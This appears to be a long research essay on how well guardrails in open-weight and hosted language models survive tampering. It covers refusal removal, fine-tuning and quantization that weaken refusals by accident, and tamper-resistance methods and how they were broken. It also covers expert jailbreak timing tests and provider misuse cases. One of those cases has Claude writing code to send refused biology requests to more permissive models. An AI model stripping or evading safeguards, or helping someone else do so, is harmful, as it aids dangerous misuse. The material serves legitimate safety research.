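*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a peer-reviewed study from October 2025, found 8,608 repositories by searching names, tags and descriptions for words that suggest someone has removed a model's restrictions. That is more than NPR counted seven months later, but only because the study's search covered every method of removal. The search terms also included "roleplay", which could bring in storytelling models whose refusals nobody had changed. The search misses any altered model whose uploader didn't mention the change.

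The study then tested 20 of the altered models, and most behaved as labeled. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some with 14 billion weights complied as often as versions five times their size.

The largest figures come from the creator of a program that removes guardrails. He told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that others had downloaded these 13 million times. He has an obvious interest in his program looking popular, and the newspaper doesn't mention an independent check.

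Even an accurate count of downloads wouldn't give the number of users. Hugging Face doesn't publish per-person figures, and someone who rents a new machine each week may download the same model each time. Some repositories don't show their downloads. Many people can also share one downloaded copy without being counted. Demand seems to be concentrated. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top 5% of uploaders accounted for over 60% of downloads, so many altered models may have hardly any users.

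These figures don't measure how much harm the models do, because developers and platforms can't see what people ask the models. Some people have good reasons to use them, and NPR mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Others want pornography. There is also anecdotal evidence of worse uses. For example, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building, but such claims are hard to verify.

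Research on crime itself would be more informative about misuse than counting files. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) comes closer to this by examining altered models that support malicious services. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't say how many of these involved altered models, and some attackers have used popular hosted chatbots with their guardrails in place. We can't tell from this record how many attackers would have been stopped if a model's refusals couldn't be removed.

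Some experts on terrorism doubt that the effect will be large. They argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees with nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a model stripped of its guardrails and run on a private computer fits that description well. He explains why terrorists might adopt such models, but doesn't establish that many have.

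### When guardrails disappear by accident

Many people weaken a model's guardrails without meaning to. A school might fine-tune an open-weight model on textbook exercises to make a homework helper, then compress it to run on the school's existing computers. Either step can make the model more willing to help a pupil do something dangerous, even when the change has nothing to do with safety.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on just 100 harmless examples. Models that had complied with almost no harmful requests before fine-tuning complied with up to 85.7% of them afterward, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The 85.7% is the worst result across several models and sets of examples, so the school might see a smaller increase.

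Choosing the training exercises carefully wouldn't prevent the damage, though. Earlier research had attributed it to a few unusual examples that conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues found comparable damage from examples that conflicted strongly with the safety training, examples that conflicted least, and examples chosen at random.

Dombrowski and colleagues found much the same in larger models. After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples, the Llama model with 8 billion weights complied with 86% of the biological weapons requests, up from virtually none. The model with 405 billion weights complied with 77%, up from 3%. Every answer in the training examples was safe, and many were explicit refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that a few safety examples can restore refusals, unless the mix of examples or the way they are written makes a big difference.

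How much further training weakens a model's refusals depends on the task. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school maths problems substantially weakened refusals in a Gemma model and a Llama model, but training on harmful material weakened them more.

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight with fewer digits. It usually makes models somewhat less safe, but *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that it can also unintentionally strengthen refusals.

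The school would probably check that the compressed helper still writes well and gets its sums right. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether this kind of check is enough by comparing 51 versions of six small models. In nine compressed versions, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while writing quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. In the worst case, a Llama model with a billion weights, refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.

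The compression method mattered a lot. Seven of the nine cases came from 11 versions in two popular formats that use four bits per weight. Another four-bit format never changed the refusal rate by more than about three points, and neither did milder compression with five bits or more. Kadadekar still advises against treating any format as safe without testing it. The exact figures may not carry over to larger models, because the study covers none with more than about 7 billion weights. It also has a single author and relies on AI models to judge the answers. But a handful of clear failures is enough to show that a quality check can miss the problem.

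The remedy is fairly simple. The school should test refusals again after each change, on the version pupils will use, and retrain the model on some safety examples if refusals have weakened. A developer that publishes compressed versions of its own model, as Meta does with Glimmer, can do part of this work by testing those versions before release.

Dombrowski and colleagues point out that malicious users can also exploit accidentally weakened refusals if the school shares its homework helper on Hugging Face or lets the public use it through a website. They wouldn't need to alter the helper themselves, and its name wouldn't contain any of the words that researchers search for when they count altered models.

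### What ordinary guardrails still do

Bengio and colleagues point out that many users lack the skill or a reason to remove a model's safeguards. For them, the model behaves as its developer trained it to. A distressed teenager who asks a chatbot about suicide isn't trying to get around its safeguards, and a refusal that directs them to support may matter a great deal. A researcher who studies altered models told NPR that some respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement, which could push an isolated person further. Trained refusals can prevent that in an unaltered model, even though an expert could remove them in minutes.

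Even intact guardrails often fail. In a pilot study, Tech Against Terrorism sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, most of them open-weight. The models fully refused 57% of the requests and gave a warning but still supplied the content for another 15%. Third parties had removed the refusals from two of the models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Hadley reports that each request was a single message, so a persistent user would probably get further with the unaltered models.

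Refusals also make casual misuse harder, though less than they used to. They stop people who give up when refused, but someone who keeps looking can find an altered copy on the same site as the original and needs only to install it on a computer that can run it. That still takes more effort than opening a chatbot in a browser, which may deter someone acting on impulse.

The hardware matters most for the largest models, which are far too big for a home computer. Hadley calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because anyone with enough machines could run a model stripped of its refusals and sell access to it. In October 2025 this was still rare among mainstream services. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one such model among the 529 on OpenRouter. People who used open-weight models there almost always got one whose refusals had not been deliberately removed.

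## Whether guardrails can be built to last

Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves nearly all of a model's knowledge in place. Researchers have therefore looked for guardrails that are harder to remove, either by making a model hard to retrain for harm or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it. Tamper resistance is how well a guardrail survives deliberate changes to the model's weights.

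Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any guardrail, so a developer can only hope to make removal difficult. Researchers often measure this difficulty in fine-tuning steps, each of which is one small update to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. They also assume an attacker with limited resources, since anyone who could train a comparable model from scratch wouldn't need to tamper with this one.

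### Removing knowledge after training

A developer can try to make a trained model forget a subject, a process called unlearning. One widely tested method, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces internal signals close to random noise, while other text produces much the same signals as before.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried RMU on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Like Dombrowski and colleagues, they measured the model's knowledge with a public set of harmless questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU cut the model's accuracy on the biology questions from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned the model in 26 ways, and its accuracy rose to 64.9% on average.

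Since a little fine-tuning brought the knowledge back, most of it had presumably never left.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues designed their own method, TAR (for "tampering attack resistance"), to withstand this kind of retraining. It starts with an ordinary safeguard such as unlearning. It then simulates attacks on the model over and over, each time adjusting the original weights so that the next attack works less well. This second stage looks for the weights θ that minimise:

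$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first half penalises harm after tampering, and the second half preserves useful skill.

- $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, which in these experiments meant 64 steps of fine-tuning.
- $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, a score that is low when the attacked model still handles dangerous text badly. For dangerous knowledge, the score falls as the model becomes less sure which word comes next.
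- $\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}$ means the average over a varied set of simulated attacks.
- $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the retain loss. It adds the model's error in predicting harmless text to a penalty for any change in its internal signals on that text, measured as a squared distance from the signals it had when the second stage began.
- $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set the balance between the two goals. For biology, the researchers used 4 and 1.

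The choice of tamper-resistance loss matters a lot. An obvious candidate is the attacker's prediction error, which Henderson and colleagues tried to increase in their 2023 work on "self-destructing models". When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of a simulated attack and then fell again, so an attacker who kept going would still succeed. When they rewarded uncertainty instead, they eventually thwarted the simulated attacks from start to finish.

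The table compares TAR with RMU and with no defence on the same Llama model. The last column covers general knowledge outside the dangerous subject.

| Subject | Accuracy with no defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other knowledge without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

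By these figures, TAR kept the model's scores on dangerous knowledge close to the level of guessing even after the attacks. But it also lowered scores on other knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer whose users can easily switch to a rival model.

The researchers also built a version of TAR to protect refusals, but it achieved much less. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

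A model trained on simulated attacks may still fail against other kinds of attack, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that some attacks worked better than others. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal try to reduce this problem with AntiDote, which trains a second network to generate simulated attacks tailored to the model's current state. This should expose the model to a wider range of tampering, but the history of TAR is a good reason to wait for independent tests.

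### Why the early claims were too strong

The TAR paper first claimed that the method could resist 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but a later version says hundreds. RepNoise turns a model's internal signals for harmful requests into noise. The RepNoise paper reported that a model treated this way still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested both defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They used only the kinds of attack that the designers had claimed to withstand, and at first they used the designers' own code. The main difference was that they ran each attack five times with random variation between runs, for example in the order of the training examples.

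That was enough to break both defences. For each of three attacks on TAR, the best of the five runs raised accuracy on the biology questions above 60%, close to the level of the undefended model. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had partly succeeded. An attacker needs only one success, so a single test run is weak evidence of safety.

Small changes to the training software or the set-up made the attacks succeed more consistently. Qi and colleagues suggest that some attacks on TAR had failed because it made the first steps of fine-tuning so unstable that the model often broke. When training went more smoothly, the dangerous knowledge largely came back.

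The way its designers reported their results also made TAR look stronger. They averaged the results of 28 attacks, but in biology 20 of the 28 were variations of the same approach on the same data. An average is also a poor guide to the worst case, which matters because attackers can share whatever works best.

The tests also missed some side effects. An early TAR model appeared to be guessing on the biology questions, but it got over 45% right when Qi and colleagues changed only the format of the questions and how they read its answers. The designers' updated model no longer had this flaw but had become overcautious about harmless biology questions.

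Qi and colleagues then checked whether the models had forgotten any of the dangerous knowledge. If they had, training on harmless material shouldn't bring it back. But the TAR model's biology knowledge largely returned after training on text the designers had wanted it to keep, and 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. Both methods seem to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

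The study covers only two methods, and later ones may do better. But in March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that the best tamper resistance independent testers had confirmed for such methods was still several hundred steps. Developers of new defences often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples.

A shared test would make such claims easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) offers such a test, running many versions of each attack to find the most damaging one. It also checks whether the attacked model is still useful, because heavy tampering can produce a model that agrees to every request but has lost much of the skill needed to help.

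### Models that break when someone retrains them

Some researchers have tried to use this loss of skill as a defence. In a self-disabling design, the developer trains the weights so that retraining the model for harm also damages its general ability, leaving the attacker with a model that complies but isn't worth using. TAR may work partly this way, given how often it broke during the first steps of an attack.

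A guardrail designed to ruin the model when someone tampers with it has to work on nearly every attempt, because an attacker who damages a downloaded model can go back to the original file and try again. TAR failed within five attempts.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested three open-weight models: a 1-billion-weight Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard; SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-weight model whose developers built safety into its early training; and Alibaba's 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5.

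The researchers used two kinds of tampering that require no training, one through the text the model receives and the other through its internal signals as it runs. Harmful answers increased substantially, even though some of the safeguards were meant to resist harmful fine-tuning. This is a particularly serious problem for self-disabling designs, because a safeguard that responds to retraining does nothing if nobody retrains the model. The study recommends that developers test all these kinds of tampering before release.

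### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If knowledge is so hard to remove from a model, it may be better to keep it out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers wanted to leave out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They first had a program search every document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list drawn from papers on risky biology. Most documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. The researchers could then use a small AI classifier to select which of the rest to drop.

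The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the list flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage, which used more specialised material. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

Testing what the models knew was difficult because always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the public set of biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other AI models could answer from the options alone, and added a test that didn't show the options together.

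On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, though circuit breaking worked slightly better than filtering there. Circuit breaking is a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes harmful text. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

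The main result was that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much tampering as models with the best after-training defences. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the filtered models on risky biology for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not teach the filtered models the risky biology. Filtering is therefore useful against accidents as well as attacks; for example, a school that adapts a filtered model for homework help is unlikely to teach it virology by mistake.

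### When someone supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When given the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered one did. A filtered model with a search tool could plausibly look up what its developer left out.

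O'Brien and colleagues respond that someone who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it. This is partly right, but a novice might still need help understanding what they found. Human experts are better than novices at finding specialist answers online, and Casper and colleagues suggest the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would use the same search results less well than an unfiltered one, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

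Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general and so better at guessing.

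### How much it costs to undo filtering

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that resisting 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Someone with the skill and equipment to run 100 steps can run several thousand more for very little money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data.

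The data could be the real obstacle. The public question sets and their accompanying documents, which are harmless by design, cost more than $200,000 to create. O'Brien and colleagues expect dangerous material to be harder to compile, since it takes experts to recognise and organise it. But once someone has compiled it, others could copy the collection as easily as they copy the weights.

Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the data left out of training is easy to get. They excluded viral proteins when training protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The filtering worked better as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights. It made the two largest models significantly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins nearly unchanged. But most of the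 effect came from a single family of viruses.

Fine-tuning on the viral proteins that had been filtered out of the training data restored the lost performance. Larger models took more computing power to restore, but restoring even the largest cost only about $47 to $79. The proteins came from a standard scientific database, so they are easy to find and an attacker wouldn't need to build an expensive collection. Biology models like these are also typically released with open weights, according to Maiwald and colleagues. How long filtering lasts therefore depends on how hard the missing data is to find.

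### Better filters

Other researchers have tried to make filtering more precise. An article on nutrition may contain one paragraph of medical advice, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or drop the entire article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous skills.

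Their largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered by document instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for developers whose models are far larger than these.

Rathi and Radford also found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This contradicts a common worry about filtering, that a model might need to know a subject to recognise which questions to refuse.

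Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and use some of the rejected documents to push knowledge out during training. Their model trains normally on filtered text, but after every 50 steps it takes one step that makes it worse at predicting medical documents. The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took for each model to catch up with an unfiltered one. For their largest model, with about a billion weights, the results were:

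| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million |

The twentyfold improvement over ordinary filtering is large, and the advantage grew with model size. But two million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's training data, so catching up still took little further training. On medical exam questions, the advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of the attack.

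Developers can also train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of the weights, then delete that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that one round of training gives the developer two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. This method resembles the modular training that Amodei hopes will make open-weight models safer.

### Why coding skill is harder to leave out

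Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why it held up for biology but has worked poorly in other studies against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. Neither behavior requires specialist knowledge, and a model can learn both from almost any kind of text.

The filter also has to be broad. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole scientific field can build a lasting safeguard, while removing a niche topic does not. A developer worried about a few dangerous techniques may therefore have to leave out much of virology. This makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, though they can partly compensate by giving it the papers they want it to use. Most other people can still use it for tasks such as summarising a contract or planning a holiday, which don't require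 virology.

Coding is different because attackers and defenders need the same understanding. To fix a security flaw, a programmer has to recognise it and work out how someone might exploit it. A laboratory that removed all discussion of security flaws from its training data would probably get a coding assistant that writes insecure programs and can't review other people's code. If the laboratory removed only accounts of attacks, the model might still work out new attacks from its general knowledge of software.

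TAR's cybersecurity results come from multiple-choice questions, and a model that fails such a test might still find a flaw by reading a program and trying things out. The results therefore don't show that a developer can remove one skill and keep the other. For a coding model, filtering doesn't replace a worst-case test before release.

### What a developer could truthfully claim

Qi and colleagues compare the problem to certifying safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A bank can use the rating to decide how often a guard should come by, even though the safe can still be opened.

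Developers could describe their guardrails in the same way, as in the table below.

| Method | What a developer could say | What it couldn't say |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | "As released, the model scores close to chance on these tests of the subject." | "The model has forgotten the subject." |
| Training against simulated attacks | "The model withstood these attacks, each repeated this many times, and lost this much general skill." | "Nobody can retrain the model for harm." |
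| Self-disabling design | "These kinds of retraining damaged the model in every run we tried." | "Tampering destroys the model." |
| Filtering training data | "The model knows little about this subject, and teaching it took this much data and computing power." | "The model cannot help anyone with this subject." |

Each claim in the middle column needs figures, which developers often leave out. Casper and colleagues say that model cards seldom include the amount of data filtered or the computing power used to filter it. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. A developer that says only that it filtered its training data has therefore told readers very little about whether the filter worked.

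## How open guardrails compare with those of hosted models

With the cooperation of leading AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already tests hosted models by timing how long its experts, posing as attackers, need to find a "universal jailbreak", a way past a model's guardrails that works for many different harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no guardrails.

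Experts with enough time can get past commercial guardrails, but some guardrails now take longer to break. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the earlier system's guardrails in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Both of those tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against unusually well. AISI found much less progress on other subjects, and simple, publicly available attacks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably safer either. Scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI thinks this variation comes mostly from how much work a company puts into its defences.

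Tests in 2026 show the same mixture. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to defeat the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. In July, FAR.AI estimated that the cost to an attacker of defeating a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four hosted models, according to its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

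The guardrails of open-weight models take much less time to break than those of the best-defended hosted models. But AISI found that they take about as long to break as those of hosted models from less careful companies, or those of well-defended models on subjects their providers have neglected. "As safe as a hosted model" is therefore a vague standard for open developers, because it depends so much on which hosted model is meant.

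Some commercial providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. This gives each customer some of the power that an open release gives everyone, and AISI warns that it may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues reported that they had undone GPT-4's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A provider can inspect the training data, test the altered model and withdraw it, though a determined customer may get past the inspection and testing.

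### Detection, bans and repair

When someone gets past a hosted model's guardrails, the provider may still notice and respond. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware or build other attack tools.

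Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases involving biology that show how a hosted model's guardrails work in practice and how they can fail. The first began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus at a military institute, in ways that could make it more dangerous.

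The blocked request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' locations, and told governments and other AI companies what it had found.

The operator was back within days and then changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would probably refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, since the operator described the change as a fix for excessive refusals. Scientists on the platform also kept reaching Claude through partner services that don't retain the content of conversations. Customers value this for privacy, but it leaves a provider with little to investigate.

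In the second case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters kept this work off its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks these models provided mostly clerical help. The filters worked well here, but the result depended on the weaker models being unable to do much harm.

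The filters allowed most of the work in the other three cases. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox for a reseller's customer. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, with largely medical aims. Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from making known biological weapons, but this was expert research that could lead to a medicine or a poison. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure developed from snake venom. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology skills only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

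Hosting also lets a provider improve its guardrails after it discovers misuse. Anthropic used what it learned from these cases to change its filters, and it added new ones for explosives and weapons after finding people using Claude to develop missiles and drones. But such measures can come too late. A group in Yemen that was working on guided rockets had already built simulation software that runs without Claude by the time Anthropic banned the group.

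Disclosures like these can't show how much misuse a provider misses. They also don't show how much harm the bans prevented, since banned users may move to another model. Anthropic chose which cases to publish and withheld the institutions' names, so outsiders can't check its judgement. It doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

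The disclosures are also a poor basis for comparing hosted and open models. Anthropic found these cases because it could see the requests, and nobody can compile a similar list for a model that runs on private computers. A count of known cases would make hosted models look worse because their providers monitor for misuse.

### The steps of a marginal-risk analysis

A fairer comparison would measure marginal risk, which is the risk an open release adds. For example, publishing the weights of a model that can write convincing scam emails may produce few extra victims if criminals can already write them by hand or with another model, and spam filters catch most of them either way.

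Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for this kind of analysis in their 2024 paper on open foundation models:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Gather evidence of what open models would add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
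6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) found that existing research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what existing technology already allows. Studies often showed that a model could produce something harmful without comparing it with a search engine or examining what defences an attacker would still face.

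### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before its release in August 2025 covers several of these steps in detail. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend over a million dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's training methods on a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model.

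They first made a copy that refused almost nothing. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology (with access to a web browser) and cybersecurity (with practice on hacking puzzles). For comparison, they tested three open-weight models in biology: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also used o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

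| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Solving problems with unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
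| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

The written answers show why OpenAI needed to alter the model. The version with its refusals intact scored zero because it declined the questions. The altered version did better than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

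In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures mostly had general causes, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly extend what open models could do in biology, without substantially advancing the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that even the altered model did not reach the High level.

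OpenAI also involved outside non-profits. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, helped run the four outside tests in the table, though Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave feedback. But OpenAI designed the study, set the threshold and made the final decision, and it didn't release the altered models for others to examine.

### How far to trust the result

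Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the harmful training they gave gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst those models could do. That underestimate makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which supports the conclusion that its release added little risk.

The test may also have understated the risk for other reasons. The training sets were fairly small, the altered model had only simple tools, and some results could shift by several points by chance. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, and Wallace and colleagues didn't test the effect of putting it back. An attacker with better data might have made the model more capable.

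The comparison with o3 is less helpful than it looks, because gpt-oss could have made a difference to novices even if it was no more capable. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse harmful requests and wasn't available to the public. They reasoned that an attacker might get past the public version's guardrails or split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. AISI's results suggest that an expert could. But OpenAI's High level is about novices, who might well have given up.

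The study also barely covers how well existing defences work or how easily society could strengthen them, which are two of Kapoor and colleagues' steps. We can't determine from test scores alone how many people with good advice about a pathogen could also obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

### Whether the conclusion still holds

OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss has held up well in cybersecurity. Much stronger open-weight models are now available, so attackers would lose little even if gpt-oss could be withdrawn.

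The study is less reassuring about newer models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks for two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. That was shorter than the six to ten months it had found for open models released between January and September 2025.

On the institute's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The institute also ran a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company's network would be harder to break into.

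One long attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on the long test, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

A lag of months can still mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill the institute had seen, and it doesn't claim that open models will catch up with these two as quickly. A later test by the British institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that the open-weight Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

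None of this shows how far open models trail in biology, which the institute's estimate doesn't cover. OpenAI treated one hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. If open models trailed by seven months there too, they would have reached a similar level around February 2026. This extrapolation is rough, but it's a good reason to repeat the gpt-oss test on current models instead of relying on the earlier result.

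Wallace and colleagues also worried that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, and warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level. A developer therefore needs to measure how dangerous its model is in absolute terms as well as relative to rival models.

A company's guardrails can keep a dangerous skill away from most people only until an open model has the same skill. AISI calls the time before that happens an "adaptation buffer", during which software companies can fix flaws and governments can prepare. A lag of four to seven months could be long enough to fix a lot of software but, on Amodei's argument about vaccines, far too short to prepare for a new virus.

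Open models may be catching up partly by training on hosted models' answers. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of open models, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its claims don't establish how much the practice shortened the lag. But a model trained this way can pick up Claude's skills without the filters and account checks that Anthropic applies to Claude.

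### What guardrails cost a defender

Guardrails can also hinder people trying to prevent harm. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face needed to find out what the intruder had done inside its systems, and wanted AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

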